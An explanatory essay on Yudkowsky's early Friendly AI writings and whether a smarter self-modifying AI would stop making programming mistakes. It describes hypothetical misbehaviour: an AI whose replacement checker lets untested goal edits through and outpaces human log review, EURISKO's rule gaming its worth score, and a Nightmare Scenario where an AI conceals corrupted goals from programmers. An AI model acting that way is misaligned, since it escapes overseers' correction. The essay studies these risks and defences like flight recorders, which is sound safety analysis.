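# Would a Sufficiently Intelligent AI Make No Programming Mistakes?

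## Self-improving AI, Friendly AI and three kinds of programming mistake

A self-improving AI finds parts of its own program that could work better, rewrites them, and continues running with the new code. Human programmers often introduce bugs when they change software, and writers on advanced AI have argued since at least 2001 over whether a machine much more intelligent than any programmer would do so too.

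If enough intelligence eliminated programming mistakes, designers could make an AI sufficiently intelligent and then let it fix its own faults, including any they had introduced. Otherwise, each time the AI rewrote itself, it would risk damaging, perhaps permanently, the part of the system that keeps it safe. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) advised designers not to rely on being able to shut the AI down when something goes wrong, and to plan as if no unrecoverable error were acceptable in the first version to surpass human intelligence.

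### Seed AI and the Singularity Institute

The question arose around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, hoped to build an AI that would start out weaker than a human and raise its own intelligence by redesigning itself. The statistician I. J. Good had already coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this idea, as Yudkowsky recounts on his website. In a mailing-list message of late 1999, Yudkowsky described an AI that redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can develop nanotechnology.

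He called such a system a seed AI. Yudkowsky's announcement *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defines a seed AI as one that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Understanding the code is harder than rewriting it. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes this understanding as a grasp of the purpose, syntax and architecture of the AI's own programming.

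Two long documents set out the institute's plan. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* dealt with how to build a general mind. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute launched on 15 June 2001, dealt with how to make that mind benevolent and keep it so. Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions stay beneficial to humans however capable it becomes. That last condition makes the problem hard. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a self-improving system would sooner or later outgrow it. He also wrote that programmer error was "nearly certain", so the design had to be able to recover from it.

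Some of the planning took place publicly on SL4, an email discussion list. In *Milestones for GISAI*, posted there, Yudkowsky (2001) named the first two milestones for a seed AI project. The parts must first work in isolation, and then all work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, for which the programmers have worked out every step and set up the machinery in advance. In a mailing list reply the following February, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the labour would go to general intelligence, 10% to self-improvement and 10% to Friendliness.

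These plans assume that people write the AI by hand, in code that the AI can then read and edit. AI systems of the 2020s were made differently. A chatbot or coding agent is built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. No person writes these weights. A training program adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs score well, and nobody can read the result the way a programmer reads source code. Ordinary code surrounds the network: the training program, the software that passes text in and out and lets the network use tools, and the tests and permission checks that limit what the network may do.

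So "its own code" can mean more than one thing for such a system. A Scientific American article on the route from today's models to superintelligence describes models turning their skills on "their own code, data and training processes". An AI agent with the right permissions can edit the surrounding code directly, but in practice it would change its weights by altering the data or the training program and then training again.

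### Goals, successors and checkers

Self-modification is any change that an AI makes to its own code, weights or goals, including building a replacement for itself. The successor is the system that exists afterwards, whether that is the edited original or a new AI built to continue its work.

A successor's actions depend on its goal system, the part of an AI that ranks outcomes and selects actions, and on its beliefs about what leads to what. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge will put the sponge in water if it knows that water makes sponges wet, but will set the sponge on fire if it falsely believes that fire does.

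A supergoal is something the AI values for itself. A subgoal has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to a supergoal, sometimes through a chain of other subgoals, as a commuter gets into the car to drive to work and drives to work to earn money. In the idealised version of a goal system the subgoals drop out, and the AI scores each possible action *a* directly:

D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × V(w), where V(w) = d₁f₁(w) + d₂f₂(w) + …

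Here w is a state of the world that might result from action a, and P(w | a) is the probability the AI gives that state if it takes the action. Each f is the degree to which the state fulfils one of the supergoals, and each d is how desirable that supergoal is. The AI takes the action with the highest D. No system has the computing power to do this for every decision, so Yudkowsky treated the formula as a standard that a working goal system would approximate by using subgoals. In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, so the net desirability of A is the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A inherits a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29.

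A checker examines a proposed change before the system accepts it. It can be the AI itself, another program, a proof verifier or a person. Checkers vary widely in what they can catch. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that Yudkowsky regarded as in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, consisted largely of rules of thumb written as code, some of which spliced and mutated others. Many of the resulting rules crashed, and EURISKO discarded them and went on. A filter like that stops code that will not run, but not code that runs and does the wrong thing.

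Yudkowsky proposed several layers of checking for Friendly AI. Some checks would run while the AI was forming a plan, others would run on the finished plan, and one would judge how far ahead the AI needed to look before acting. For example, dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window requires a longer look at the consequences than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI that considered both equally briefly could miss a pedestrian below the window, even if it understood gravity well and didn't want to hurt anyone.

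The usual check for software is testing, which means running the changed program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Testing covers only the chosen inputs, and even a routine that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The proof covers every input, provided its stated assumptions hold.

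### An AI replaces its own checker

Suppose a seed AI's designers wrote an ordinary program to check the AI's edits to itself. The checker runs the edited system through 10,000 recorded test cases, which takes an hour, and accepts the edit only if every answer is right. This limits the AI to 24 edits a day, so it writes a replacement checker that needs only 30 seconds. The AI submits the replacement to the old checker like any other edit, the replacement passes, and the AI installs it.

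This is a modest change, and the early texts expected seed AIs to begin with changes of about this size. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, thought that a young seed AI would have to concentrate on small parts of itself, where the programmers could supply a simple measure of success. Speed is such a measure, and his *Creating Friendly AI* gives a faster sorting algorithm as an example of an improvement that programmer and AI would both arrive at. Speeding up a checker is riskier than speeding up a sorting routine, though, because every later edit has to pass it. The case also applies to a coding agent built around a trained network, since the checker there is also ordinary code, which the agent could rewrite if it had permission.

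An implementation error is code that departs from its specification. Suppose the replacement checker saves time by storing test results, so it doesn't have to retest parts of the system that haven't changed. But it stores each result under the part's name and doesn't check whether the contents have changed. The AI edits its planning module on Monday, and the checker tests the module and records a pass. When the AI edits the module again on Tuesday, the checker finds Monday's pass and accepts the new version without running any of the 10,000 test cases that the specification requires for every edit. The old checker could easily have approved the replacement despite this error if none of its test cases involved editing the same module twice. Someone who ran the two checkers side by side would eventually see them disagree about a faulty edit.

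A specification error occurs when code meets its specification but the specification is not what the designers wanted. If the bug with the names is removed, the replacement checker runs every test every time, but it still has a specification error. The designers wanted a checker that would let no edit alter what the AI pursues, but their specification required only 10,000 right answers, on cases all taken from everyday work. An edit to the goal system that changes the AI's ranking of outcomes only in an emergency will get all 10,000 right and go through. The old checker never let such an edit through, because one of its programmers had added a line refusing any edit to the goal system's files. That rule was never put in the specification, and the AI worked from the specification, so its replacement lacks the line. To find this fault, somebody has to remember what the specification was for,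 because even a careful comparison of the new code with the specification will turn up nothing.

A prediction error occurs when a programmer makes a change as intended but wrongly predicts its effects. Suppose the specification now includes the rule about the goal system, and the replacement checker obeys it. The AI predicted that a faster checker would shorten the wait for each edit and change nothing else. But the designers had been reading the log of accepted edits every morning, at most 24 entries, and occasionally caught an edit that had passed every test but still looked wrong to a person. At 30 seconds per edit, the log can grow by 2,880 entries a day, which is too many for anyone to read, so the human review lapses. The checker has no bugs and does exactly what the designers wanted a checker to do.

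All three kinds of mistake can occur with the scoring formula. A program that adds up the sum incorrectly contains an implementation error. If the supergoals and their weights (the f and d terms) don't match what the designers meant, that is a specification error, and the AI will pursue the wrong thing even if its arithmetic is perfect. A wrong value for P(w | a) is a prediction error, as with the burning sponge.

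How a mistake is classified depends on what the specification includes. If the designers had specified that the system must never accept more edits in a day than a person can read, the unlimited replacement would count as an implementation error, even though the code and its consequences would be the same. The distinctions are even less clear for trained networks, because nobody writes a line-by-line specification for the weights. The closest equivalent is the objective that the training program rewards, and designers may choose that badly too.

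Yudkowsky divided mistakes differently, separating "non-malicious" mistakes, in which a goal system fails to achieve its own supergoals, from failures in which the supergoals change or the AI misunderstands them. The non-malicious class includes unforeseen side effects, simple factual errors and putting on one's shoes before one's socks, so it covers both prediction errors and many implementation errors. Alex_Altair's wiki summary of Yudkowsky's book *Creating Friendly AI* comes closer to the threefold division, because it sorts errors by how Yudkowsky expected them to be corrected. He expected better knowledge to correct mistakes in subgoals, which rest on predictions, and a seed AI's command of its own source code to correct errors in that code. Correcting errors in the supergoals would require programmers to build the goal system from the start to treat its own supergoals as possibly mistaken.

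## The argument that mistakes disappear as intelligence grows

An AI that makes a mistake usually gets less of what it wants, so it has a reason to find the cause and fix it. Yudkowsky based his case for self-correction on this point. The case covers what he calls non-malicious mistakes, in which the AI has the right supergoals but pursues them badly.

Many such mistakes come from thinking too little before acting. Suppose an AI plans to drive to the office and then learns that the office is closed. The plan should lose its value at once, since driving there no longer achieves anything the AI wants. But working out every consequence of a new fact takes computing time, and an AI that hasn't yet reconsidered the plan will set off anyway. Yudkowsky expected these lapses to become less severe as the AI grew more competent, provided that it examined its own goal system and regarded the delay as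 a malfunction. If it considered the delay part of its design, it would have no reason to shorten it.

He thought non-malicious mistakes were among the least frightening failures because each one makes the AI less likely to repeat it. The AI sees that the result was bad by its own standards, traces it to the part of its thinking that produced it, and changes that part so that the general problem doesn't come back. For example, the replacement checker stored test results under the names of modules, so it accepted Tuesday's edit because the module had passed Monday's test. If Tuesday's edit makes the AI's plans worse, the AI can trace the trouble to the planning module and then to the checker, and correct the way the checker stores results. It can also search the rest of its code for other places that reuse an old result without checking whether anything has changed, so one visible failure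 might lead it to fix a dozen hidden ones.

Yudkowsky called a non-malicious mistake "literally anti-catastrophic". He considered a failure catastrophic if the AI no longer wants to be Friendly afterward, and so no longer wants anyone to undo the damage. After a non-malicious mistake, the AI wants to be Friendly as much as before and knows a little more about how.

### Noticing a mistake before acting

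Some mistakes do too much damage for an AI to learn by making them, so it has to catch them in advance. Yudkowsky thought no simple formula could do this, because preventing mistakes is "as deep a task as intelligence itself". An AI has to predict what a plan will do both to find plans that work and to see which ones will go wrong, and this is the main reason to expect errors to fall as intelligence grows. A programmer can add a rule against a particular mistake, but the rule covers only what the programmer thought of, and Yudkowsky warned that such special cases can keep the AI from discovering the general case.

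His example of the falling refrigerator shows how much an AI needs in order to avoid even a crude mistake. It needs to know that heavy objects fall and that fast-moving objects injure people, and it needs enough computing power to combine these facts and predict an injury. But first it has to realise that the action needs careful thought. A person senses this immediately and checks whether anyone is on the pavement below.

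Yudkowsky thought an AI could be far worse than people at sensing which actions are dangerous. By his figures, the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each working at 200 cycles a second, which makes 20 million billion signals a second. People have about one conscious thought a second, so the brain has plenty of capacity to check each one for danger. The AI he pictured ran on 32 processors at 2 gigahertz, or 64 billion cycles a second, and might have thousands of small thoughts in that second. The hardware figures date from 2001, but the difficulty doesn't depend on them, because any system that makes many decisions quickly can examine most of them only briefly.

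The layered checks limit this effort. While the AI is inventing a plan, it uses only quick rules of thumb to look for local problems. It makes the more demanding prediction only for a finished plan, and only if the action could have large or irreversible consequences. An AI that considers 1,000 ways of getting rid of a refrigerator therefore runs that prediction once instead of 1,000 times. Yudkowsky conceded that the method isn't foolproof. A final check can reject a dangerous plan, but it only partly makes up for ignoring passers-by while making the plan. He offered the method as a temporary measure until the AI had general intelligence.

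He also described a mistake that could get past every layer, which he called autonomic blindness. An AI might clear one particular bit throughout its memory without deciding to, because a million small decisions each cleared a 64-kilobyte block. No single decision would be large enough to prompt a closer look. To catch this, he suggested a program that randomly samples low-level decisions and raises an alarm when unexpectedly many do the same thing. If all else failed, the designers could make the AI look far ahead before every action, however trivial, and take its real-world actions one at a time.

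Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to need these remedies. He reasoned that an AI has to be intelligent to be a significant threat to humanity, and that it would have solved the problem on the way to becoming that intelligent. He estimated that no AI able to harm even one person would have autonomic blindness.

### Why a fault in the code would not last

One reason to think otherwise is that software can be brittle, and a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Formal logic is brittle too. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that believed whatever it could prove from its axioms would be useless after one contradiction. It could prove 2 + 2 = 5 as easily as 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky replied that a general intelligence is not a formal system of this kind. A person who notices that two beliefs conflict stops to work out which is wrong. Yudkowsky expected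 a seed AI to do the same, with its programmers resolving the conflicts for it early in its development.

He also argued that a seed AI would restore useful parts that it lost. Suppose the programmers give the AI a fast sorting algorithm and somebody replaces it with a slower one. The AI will switch back when it notices. If somebody also deletes its memory of the fast algorithm, the AI will eventually look for the fastest one it can devise and find one as good. Even if the whole sorting function disappears, the AI will write a new one when it notices, unless the loss has crippled it. In each case, the AI restores the code because it still has a use for sorted lists.

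The same reasoning predicts that faults will disappear, since the AI has no use for them. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who writes code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore contrary evidence. A young AI would believe this, and believe that it believed it. But once the AI could ask whether its beliefs were well founded, it would find this one unsupported and remove the code. He concluded that nobody can introduce an error into a seed AI and expect it to last until the AI matures.

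Sorting is a favourable case because anyone can tell whether a list is in order and how long the sorting took. Yudkowsky recognised a limit to the argument, writing that a seed AI could overcome errors in its source code, or at least those that don't affect what it believes its function to be. The AI also needs enough working code at the start to think its improvements through. Yudkowsky gave a separate argument for how an AI might correct its supergoals.

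Programmers might unknowingly leave errors in the code, for instance by building in an assumption they don't realize they hold. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI could examine its source code, find the assumption and remove it. The programmers would help by deliberately giving the AI a prejudice against unconscious preconceptions. He contrasted such an AI with a toaster oven, which sets fire to bread as blindly as it toasts it because it has no knowledge of its purpose, and with humans, who can't inspect their own brain cells or slow down a past thought to see how it happened.

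The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later gave a similar description on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007). In his account, a self-improving system has models of its program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it uses to reason. It writes code and monitors itself running that code to learn from its own behaviour.

An AI with access to code would also need to be good at reading it. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a part of an AI that would perceive code much as the human visual cortex perceives a scene. The visual cortex picks out edges and shapes before a person starts to think about what the objects are. A codic cortex would likewise pick out small features of a program, then larger ones, and present the result to the rest of the mind. Human programmers have no such sense and must work through unfamiliar code a piece at a time. If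 that is the main reason bugs are common, an AI with a codic cortex could make far fewer of them.

It is hard to know how much a special sense for code would add, since people become good at many things through practice alone. The codic cortex that Yudkowsky described would notice features of code but wouldn't turn goals into designs. It might show the AI that its checker reuses old test results, but it wouldn't show that the designers had forgotten to forbid edits to the goal system.

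People who heard about Friendly AI most often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if a subgoal replaced the supergoal it was meant to serve. For example, an AI might explore because exploring helps it benefit people, and then come to value exploring more than benefiting people. He compared this to taking a block from the bottom of a tower to put on top. A subgoal in his design has no value of its own, so if exploring kept its value after it stopped helping anyone, that would be "a bug that the AI can recognize as a bug".

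### Early warnings and the option to wait

People watching an AI can also learn from its mistakes. Yudkowsky expected a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI do something unfriendly. He expected several dozen unrecoverable crashes before a mistake that stopped the AI from wanting to be Friendly, and several dozen obvious failures of this catastrophic kind before one that went unnoticed in the source code. So if a project has had many harmless bugs and no obvious catastrophic failure, it probably hasn't had a hidden one either.

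These figures are guesses, and Yudkowsky had no seed AI to test them on. The inference also requires hidden failures to have much the same causes as visible ones, so that few visible failures imply few hidden ones. In a footnote, he added that the watchers still couldn't relax and could only estimate a low probability. He also described a nightmare scenario in which an early error wrecks the goal system unnoticed.

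An AI that knows it is prone to mistakes can also put off dangerous actions. People often can't do this, because they compete with others who take risks. Yudkowsky thought an AI could be much more cautious, and wait hours, weeks or years until better software or hardware made it competent to act. He had in mind a single seed AI far ahead of everyone else. Waiting would be riskier if a rival AI were willing to go first. It also wouldn't protect the AI from a danger like the refrigerator if the AI never recognised it.

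### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky wrote that mistakes become less likely as intelligence increases, and that an AI's ability to cause real damage is "presumably linked to intelligence". He therefore thought it "quite possible" that large-scale mistakes would no longer be an issue by the time an AI reached human level. He was more confident about superintelligence, since it seemed intuitively obvious to him that a superintelligent AI would not make the "blindingly obvious mistakes" that people usually bring up in disaster scenarios.

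He immediately added that this assumption was not "conservative" in the engineer's sense. A banker making a conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half as many drivers as expected will cross it, while the engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. For an AI project, the engineer's approach means planning for buggy software, unreliable hardware and programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors. It also means planning for an AI that goes from modest ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours, whether or not anyone thinks this is likely.

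Yudkowsky justified this partly by the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic system could endanger a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. He noted that, on a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of the more powerful AI should count as much as the certainty of the weaker one. He didn't follow that calculation strictly, but he thought it showed that designers should prepare for the more powerful AI.

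So he wanted Friendliness to survive a good deal of damage, including "any number of programming errors" and stray radiation that flips a bit in memory. He didn't expect this to be very hard if a self-modifying AI wrote the code, though he thought it might be difficult for an AI below human level. Even the protection against programming errors therefore depended partly on the AI being a good programmer.

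Yudkowsky expected mistakes to become rarer and blatant ones to stop. He did not claim that mistakes would ever disappear entirely, and wrote in the same document that "nothing in this world is perfectly safe". The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would make no programming mistakes goes well beyond his. An AI could fit his description and still occasionally make a subtle mistake in a part of its code where such mistakes matter a great deal.

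### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky made these points in several places and never set them out as a single argument. Together they amount to something like this:

1. On a given task, an AI makes fewer errors the more intelligent it is.
2. The AI sees its errors as errors.
3. It repairs them before they do serious harm.
4. Its repairs add fewer faults than they remove.
5. The AI gains the power to do serious harm no earlier than the competence to avoid doing it by mistake.

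If all five hold, the faults the programmers left behind will dwindle, and the AI will stop making dangerous mistakes before it can do much damage with them.

Premise 1 assumes that avoiding mistakes takes the same ability as making good plans. It also assumes that the task stays the same, but a self-improving AI could attempt harder edits as it became more intelligent, and make as many errors per edit as before. The premise doesn't cover existing bugs either. An AI that writes perfect code from now on can still have a bug that somebody else wrote last year.

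Premises 2, 3 and 4 deal with the old faults. Yudkowsky supported premise 2 with his examples of the green sky and the hidden preconception, in which the AI reads its own code and finds something it has no reason to keep. Layered checks and the option to wait support premise 3, because both give the AI a chance to catch a mistake before acting on it.

He said least about premise 4. His sorting example assumes that the AI can substitute a better algorithm without breaking something else. Suppose an AI's code starts with 100 faults, and each repair introduces 0.2 new ones on average. Repairing the 100 creates 20 more, repairing those creates 4, and so on, so about 125 repairs clear them all. If each repair introduces 1.1 new faults instead, the 100 become 110 and then 121, and the AI makes its code worse by working on it. The code can also get worse while the number of faults falls, if the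 AI exchanges many trivial faults for a few serious ones.

Premise 5 allows the AI to make mistakes while it is weak, provided that it stops making dangerous ones before it becomes powerful. This is plausible for an AI that has to gain power through its own intelligence, because inventing nanotechnology presumably takes more intelligence than noticing that a refrigerator might land on someone. But people can also give power to an unintelligent AI, such as by putting it in charge of a city's traffic, where it can kill drivers on its first day.

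## The objection that the argument is circular

A critic could fairly call the argument circular, because it assumes the competence it is meant to explain. An AI has to be a good programmer to repair its own code safely, but in Yudkowsky's plan it becomes a good programmer largely by repairing its own code. The AI also judges each repair with a mind that runs on the code being repaired.

Yudkowsky answered parts of this objection, usually while discussing something else, so the full version given here is a reconstruction. It combines three complaints. The first is that the claim may be true only because of how "sufficiently intelligent" is defined. The second is that the AI needs competence to edit itself safely, but it gets that competence from earlier edits, which it made when it was less competent. The third is that a fault in the AI's code can also affect the part of the AI that looks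 for faults, and so go unnoticed. Answering one of these complaints does not necessarily answer the other two.

### What "sufficiently intelligent" means

The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI makes no programming mistakes is irrefutable but useless if "sufficiently intelligent" means "intelligent enough to make no mistakes". It is like saying that a sufficiently strong rope never breaks, which doesn't help anyone choose a rope because any rope that breaks can be called too weak. If an AI proved new theorems, ran a company and then put a bug in its own checker, a defender of the claim could reply that it wasn't intelligent enough yet.

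The argument is not circular if intelligence is measured by something other than the absence of mistakes. Researchers could, for example, score AIs on how quickly they learn unfamiliar games and separately count the faults they introduce per thousand edits. They could then test the claim that AIs scoring above 500 introduce no faults, and a single fault from an AI that scored 600 would refute it. It would be hard, though, to find evidence that such AIs introduce no faults at all, rather than very few. If the fault rate halved every time the score doubled, a high enough score would bring the rate below one in a billion edits, but no score would bring it to zero.

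Yudkowsky's own claim isn't empty in this way, because he said only that mistakes become less likely as intelligence increases, which could turn out to be false. But a practical form of the problem came up when he discussed rules that a young AI should obey until it can judge for itself. He wrote that a "sufficiently intelligent" AI must be able to see when such a rule no longer holds. But a young AI can't tell whether it is still young, and if it decides that it is sufficiently intelligent, it has probably made a mistake, like a person who believes he is too altruistic for power to corrupt him.

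His solution was to let the AI ignore the rule once it had transhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He reasoned that an honest young AI might overestimate itself a little, but not by enough to use up the margin. A dishonest estimate would mean that the AI had already stopped wanting to be Friendly, in which case no rule would restrain it. He also thought that an AI, unlike a person, wouldn't be tempted to think more highly of itself when a rule became inconvenient. This could work if the designers knew where to set the margin, but for that they would need to know how much intelligence goes with trustworthy judgement and how to measure it in a half-finished AI.

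### Early edits and the Nightmare Scenario

Gaining competence through a series of edits isn't circular in itself. Toolmakers used crude lathes to make parts for more accurate ones, and an AI with modest competence could likewise make simple edits, then use what it gained to make harder ones. The process would be circular only if the first edit required the competence gained from the last.

In Yudkowsky's design, the process starts with programmers, who supply what the young AI can't yet produce. He thought it acceptable to add a feature that was "unstable today if it becomes stable tomorrow", meaning one that the AI would eventually have invented for itself. The programmers would make mistakes too, but a mature AI could correct them later, provided that none had made recovery impossible. The comparison with lathes fails on this condition, because a machinist who spoils a part can cut another,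 but a self-modifying AI can damage its own ability to recognize mistakes.

Yudkowsky himself described such a case and called it the Nightmare Scenario. An infant AI makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system, and the people watching don't notice. At that point the AI is intelligent enough to hide the problem from its programmers, but not yet intelligent enough to search its source code and past actions for mistakes.

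The danger depends on whether the AI learns to deceive its programmers before it learns to audit its own code. Suppose it learns to deceive them in month 8 and to audit its code in month 14. If an edit wrecks the goal system in month 5, the AI can't hide the change, so the programmers have a good chance of noticing odd behaviour and restoring a backup. In month 15, the AI would examine the same edit and reject it. But if it makes the edit in month 10, it acquires new goals and conceals them. By month 14 it could easily find the error, but it has no reason to correct it, because nothing is wrong by the standards of its new goals, and becoming more intelligent only makes it better at hiding them.

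This gap wouldn't exist if the AI learned to audit itself before it learned to hide a goal. Nothing guarantees that order, and there is some reason to fear the reverse. Hiding a goal may take only a rough idea of what the programmers look at, while finding every edit that could damage the goal system takes something close to the competence that the argument is meant to establish.

Yudkowsky looked for remedies by reversing each part of the scenario. Designers could make the AI less prone to error, make it harder for one error to destroy the whole goal system, and detect errors better as they occur. They could also make the AI better able to inspect the code that keeps it Friendly, and use the present AI to make concealment harder for a future one.

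### The safeguards of 2001

Putting off risky actions protects bystanders while the AI waits to become more competent. But much of the improvement in its software would come from its own edits, and any of those could start the Nightmare Scenario. So Yudkowsky extended the same caution to edits, saying that an AI should not change its goal system if it can't predict what the change would do. The AI needs little intelligence to recognise these changes if it treats every edit that explicitly refers to the goal system as suspect, and it can relax the ban as its predictions improve. But an edit can affect the goal system without referring to it. For example, installing the replacement checker that stored old test results changed only the checker, but it still let untested edits through.

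An ethical injunction is a rule that an AI follows without exception because it is more likely to break the rule wrongly than rightly. Yudkowsky's main example is that an AI must not hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A young AI could argue for breaking this rule on the grounds that the programmers might misunderstand a harmless thought and make a damaging change. But suppose 100 young AIs each concluded that they had to hide something, and only 5 were right. An AI that can't tell whether it is one of the 5 does best to hide nothing, especially if the other 95 would do far more harm by hiding than the 5 would prevent.

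Yudkowsky recognised that an AI that had already stopped wanting to be Friendly probably wouldn't care about the injunction. He thought the injunction was mainly useful before that point, while the AI still agreed with its programmers and could help them build defences against a later, damaged version of itself. These defences should stop every attempt at concealment, including justified ones. If they stopped only the attempts that the later AI considered unjustified, they would fail whenever its judgement had gone wrong.

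One such defence was the flight recorder. The AI would run on hardware that always does the same thing when given the same inputs, and the designers would record every input, with its exact timing, on storage that nobody could alter. They could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment, including the moment when it first intended to hide something, which must come before any hiding. Programmers who miss that intention this year may find it in five years with better tools, so the AI would have to hide it from every tool ever built.

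The recorder is the best answer to the complaint about timing because it doesn't need the young AI to be good at anything. But replaying the AI's whole history takes as much computing as the AI has used since it began, and Yudkowsky noted that a full check of a three-year-old project might take three years. An AI that became superintelligent within weeks would be beyond human control long before the check finished. People would also have to write the analysis tools without the AI's help, because nobody could fully trust a tool that the AI had worked on.

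Yudkowsky doubted that the Singularity Institute could afford a flight recorder at the start. His cheaper version would write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't change. This works only if the AI's wish to conceal appears in a summary, the summary reaches storage before the AI can carry out its plan, and somebody recognises the wish.

Wisdom tournaments were meant to prepare the AI for faults that nobody had foreseen. Programmers build defences against the problems they expect, so they learn little about other problems by watching those defences work. In a tournament, the AI solves a problem and then solves it again under a handicap, perhaps with some of its knowledge switched off or errors added to its reasoning. Yudkowsky imagined harsh versions with unreliable simulated hardware, random changes to the software, false information and an instinct to kill. If the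 AI stayed Friendly through all this, he would be more confident that it could survive a natural fault.

Running an AI with an instinct to kill would be dangerous, even inside a sealed program. Yudkowsky suggested that the real AI should imagine the damaged one, read all of its thoughts and stop imagining it if it tried to escape, but he wasn't sure this would work. He wanted one layer of protection that could handle trouble twice as bad as expected and another that could handle trouble ten times as bad. If the weaker layer failed, the project should abandon the exercise or at least strengthen its protection. A young AI could use tournaments to test its ordinary reasoning, but he reserved the tests of Friendliness for a mature AI, so they would come too late for the infant in the Nightmare Scenario.

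With these safeguards, the timing complaint doesn't defeat the argument, but it does mean that the AI's safety depends at first on people noticing errors, even though the AI was supposed to fix people's errors.

### Judging code with the same code

EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that wrote and changed its own rules, ran into the problem of checking in the early 1980s. It rated each rule by its worth, up to a maximum of 999. In a passage from 1983 that Yudkowsky quotes, Lenat recalls that one new rule quickly scored almost the maximum without discovering anything. Whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it. Under a second rule, all rules written by the machine were terrible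 and should be deleted. Luckily, EURISKO applied this rule to itself early on and deleted it.

Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would probably work for a young AI but not for a mature one that could rewrite everything. A mature AI would judge changes to its goal system by the goals it already had. When people asked how he would stop such an AI from changing its goal system, he answered that he wouldn't, but would try to build an AI that saw bad changes as bad. He used Gandhi as an example. Gandhi was free to become evil, but he had no reason to want to, because he cared about people and the change would have hurt them. Yudkowsky said this isn't circular logic, because Gandhi is only asking for a reason before he changes.

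Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky distinguished a goal from the code that stores it. A man reasons in a circle if he says he cares about hamburgers because he would otherwise have fewer of them, but not if he refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence, even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision. An AI can likewise protect the code that holds its goals because that code helps it achieve them.

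The Gandhi answer explains why an AI with good goals would want to keep them, but it does not show that the AI would notice an edit that accidentally damages them. The AI that installed the faulty replacement checker accepted it because none of the test cases edited the same module twice, not because it wanted to let bad edits through. Gandhi was also an adult with a settled philosophy, so we can learn little from his example about an infant AI whose goals are still half-built.

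Yudkowsky conceded that "some causal circularity in goal systems may be irreducible", since the goal system as a whole evaluates its own parts. Even the programmers' advice doesn't fully remove the circularity, because the AI weighs that advice using standards the programmers gave it. He was reassured that an AI designed to examine itself has no reason to go easy on itself, which removes one source of error, the human habit of making excuses. But an AI whose way of looking for faults is itself faulty may miss the fault, however strict it means to be.

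*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, addresses the general problem. Someone who asks whether to trust his own brain has to answer with that brain. If he hands the question to a computer program, his brain still decides to trust the program. Yudkowsky accepted that justification eventually goes in a loop, but he distinguished this loop from ordinary circular logic. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The paper has no connection with any helium atom, so it could be right only by coincidence. A brain has a history that connects it with the world, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that were hopeless at reasoning.

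The same essay describes minds for which the loop fails. They believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using this rule even though it never works, they answer that it has never worked before. They judge the rule by the rule itself, so they count every failure in its favour. This is an extreme example of a fault shared by the thing being checked and its checker, which makes the check pass when it should fail.

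Yudkowsky replied that humans evolved, so they are not random minds that happened to settle into a consistent set of errors. A seed AI did not evolve, so it has to rely instead on its programmers' tests and its own experience of checking whether its predictions come true. Those should expose a fault that spoils everyday reasoning, since an AI that expected the opposite of whatever usually happens would fail at almost everything. They protect much less well against a fault that matters only in rare cases, such as a change to how the AI ranks outcomes that takes effect only in an emergency.

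He advised questioning everything with all the ability one's mind currently has, changing whatever fails, and then looking again with the improved mind. This answers the charge that self-examination is worthless because it is circular, and it supports the idea that a mind can improve step by step from a poor start. But it doesn't show that the examination finds every fault. A system that accepts only what it can prove has a related difficulty in trusting itself, which Löb's theorem in logic makes precise.

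Yudkowsky had come close to stating the complaint about checking six years earlier, in a message to the SL4 mailing list. He imagined a programmer teaching an AI called Aileen that if its plans horrify its programmers, the programmers are probably right and it is probably wrong. Aileen objects that the foundations of its reasoning would then override this rule and "cause me to see myself as correct". The programmer suggests that it treat every statement as possibly false, since the world might have come into being five minutes ago, with false memories. Aileen finds this hardly helps, because doubt about everything gives it no particular reason to side with the programmers.

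A difference in consequences finally persuades Aileen. It can probably recover later if it gives in and the programmers are wrong, but probably not if it refuses and they are right. Suppose the recoverable error does 1 unit of harm and the other does 1,000, and that Aileen is 90% sure it is right. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it gives in and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 if it refuses, so it should give in unless it is more than about 99.9% sure. This safeguard therefore still works if a fault makes an AI somewhat overconfident, but not if the fault makes it certain or distorts its estimate of which errors are recoverable.

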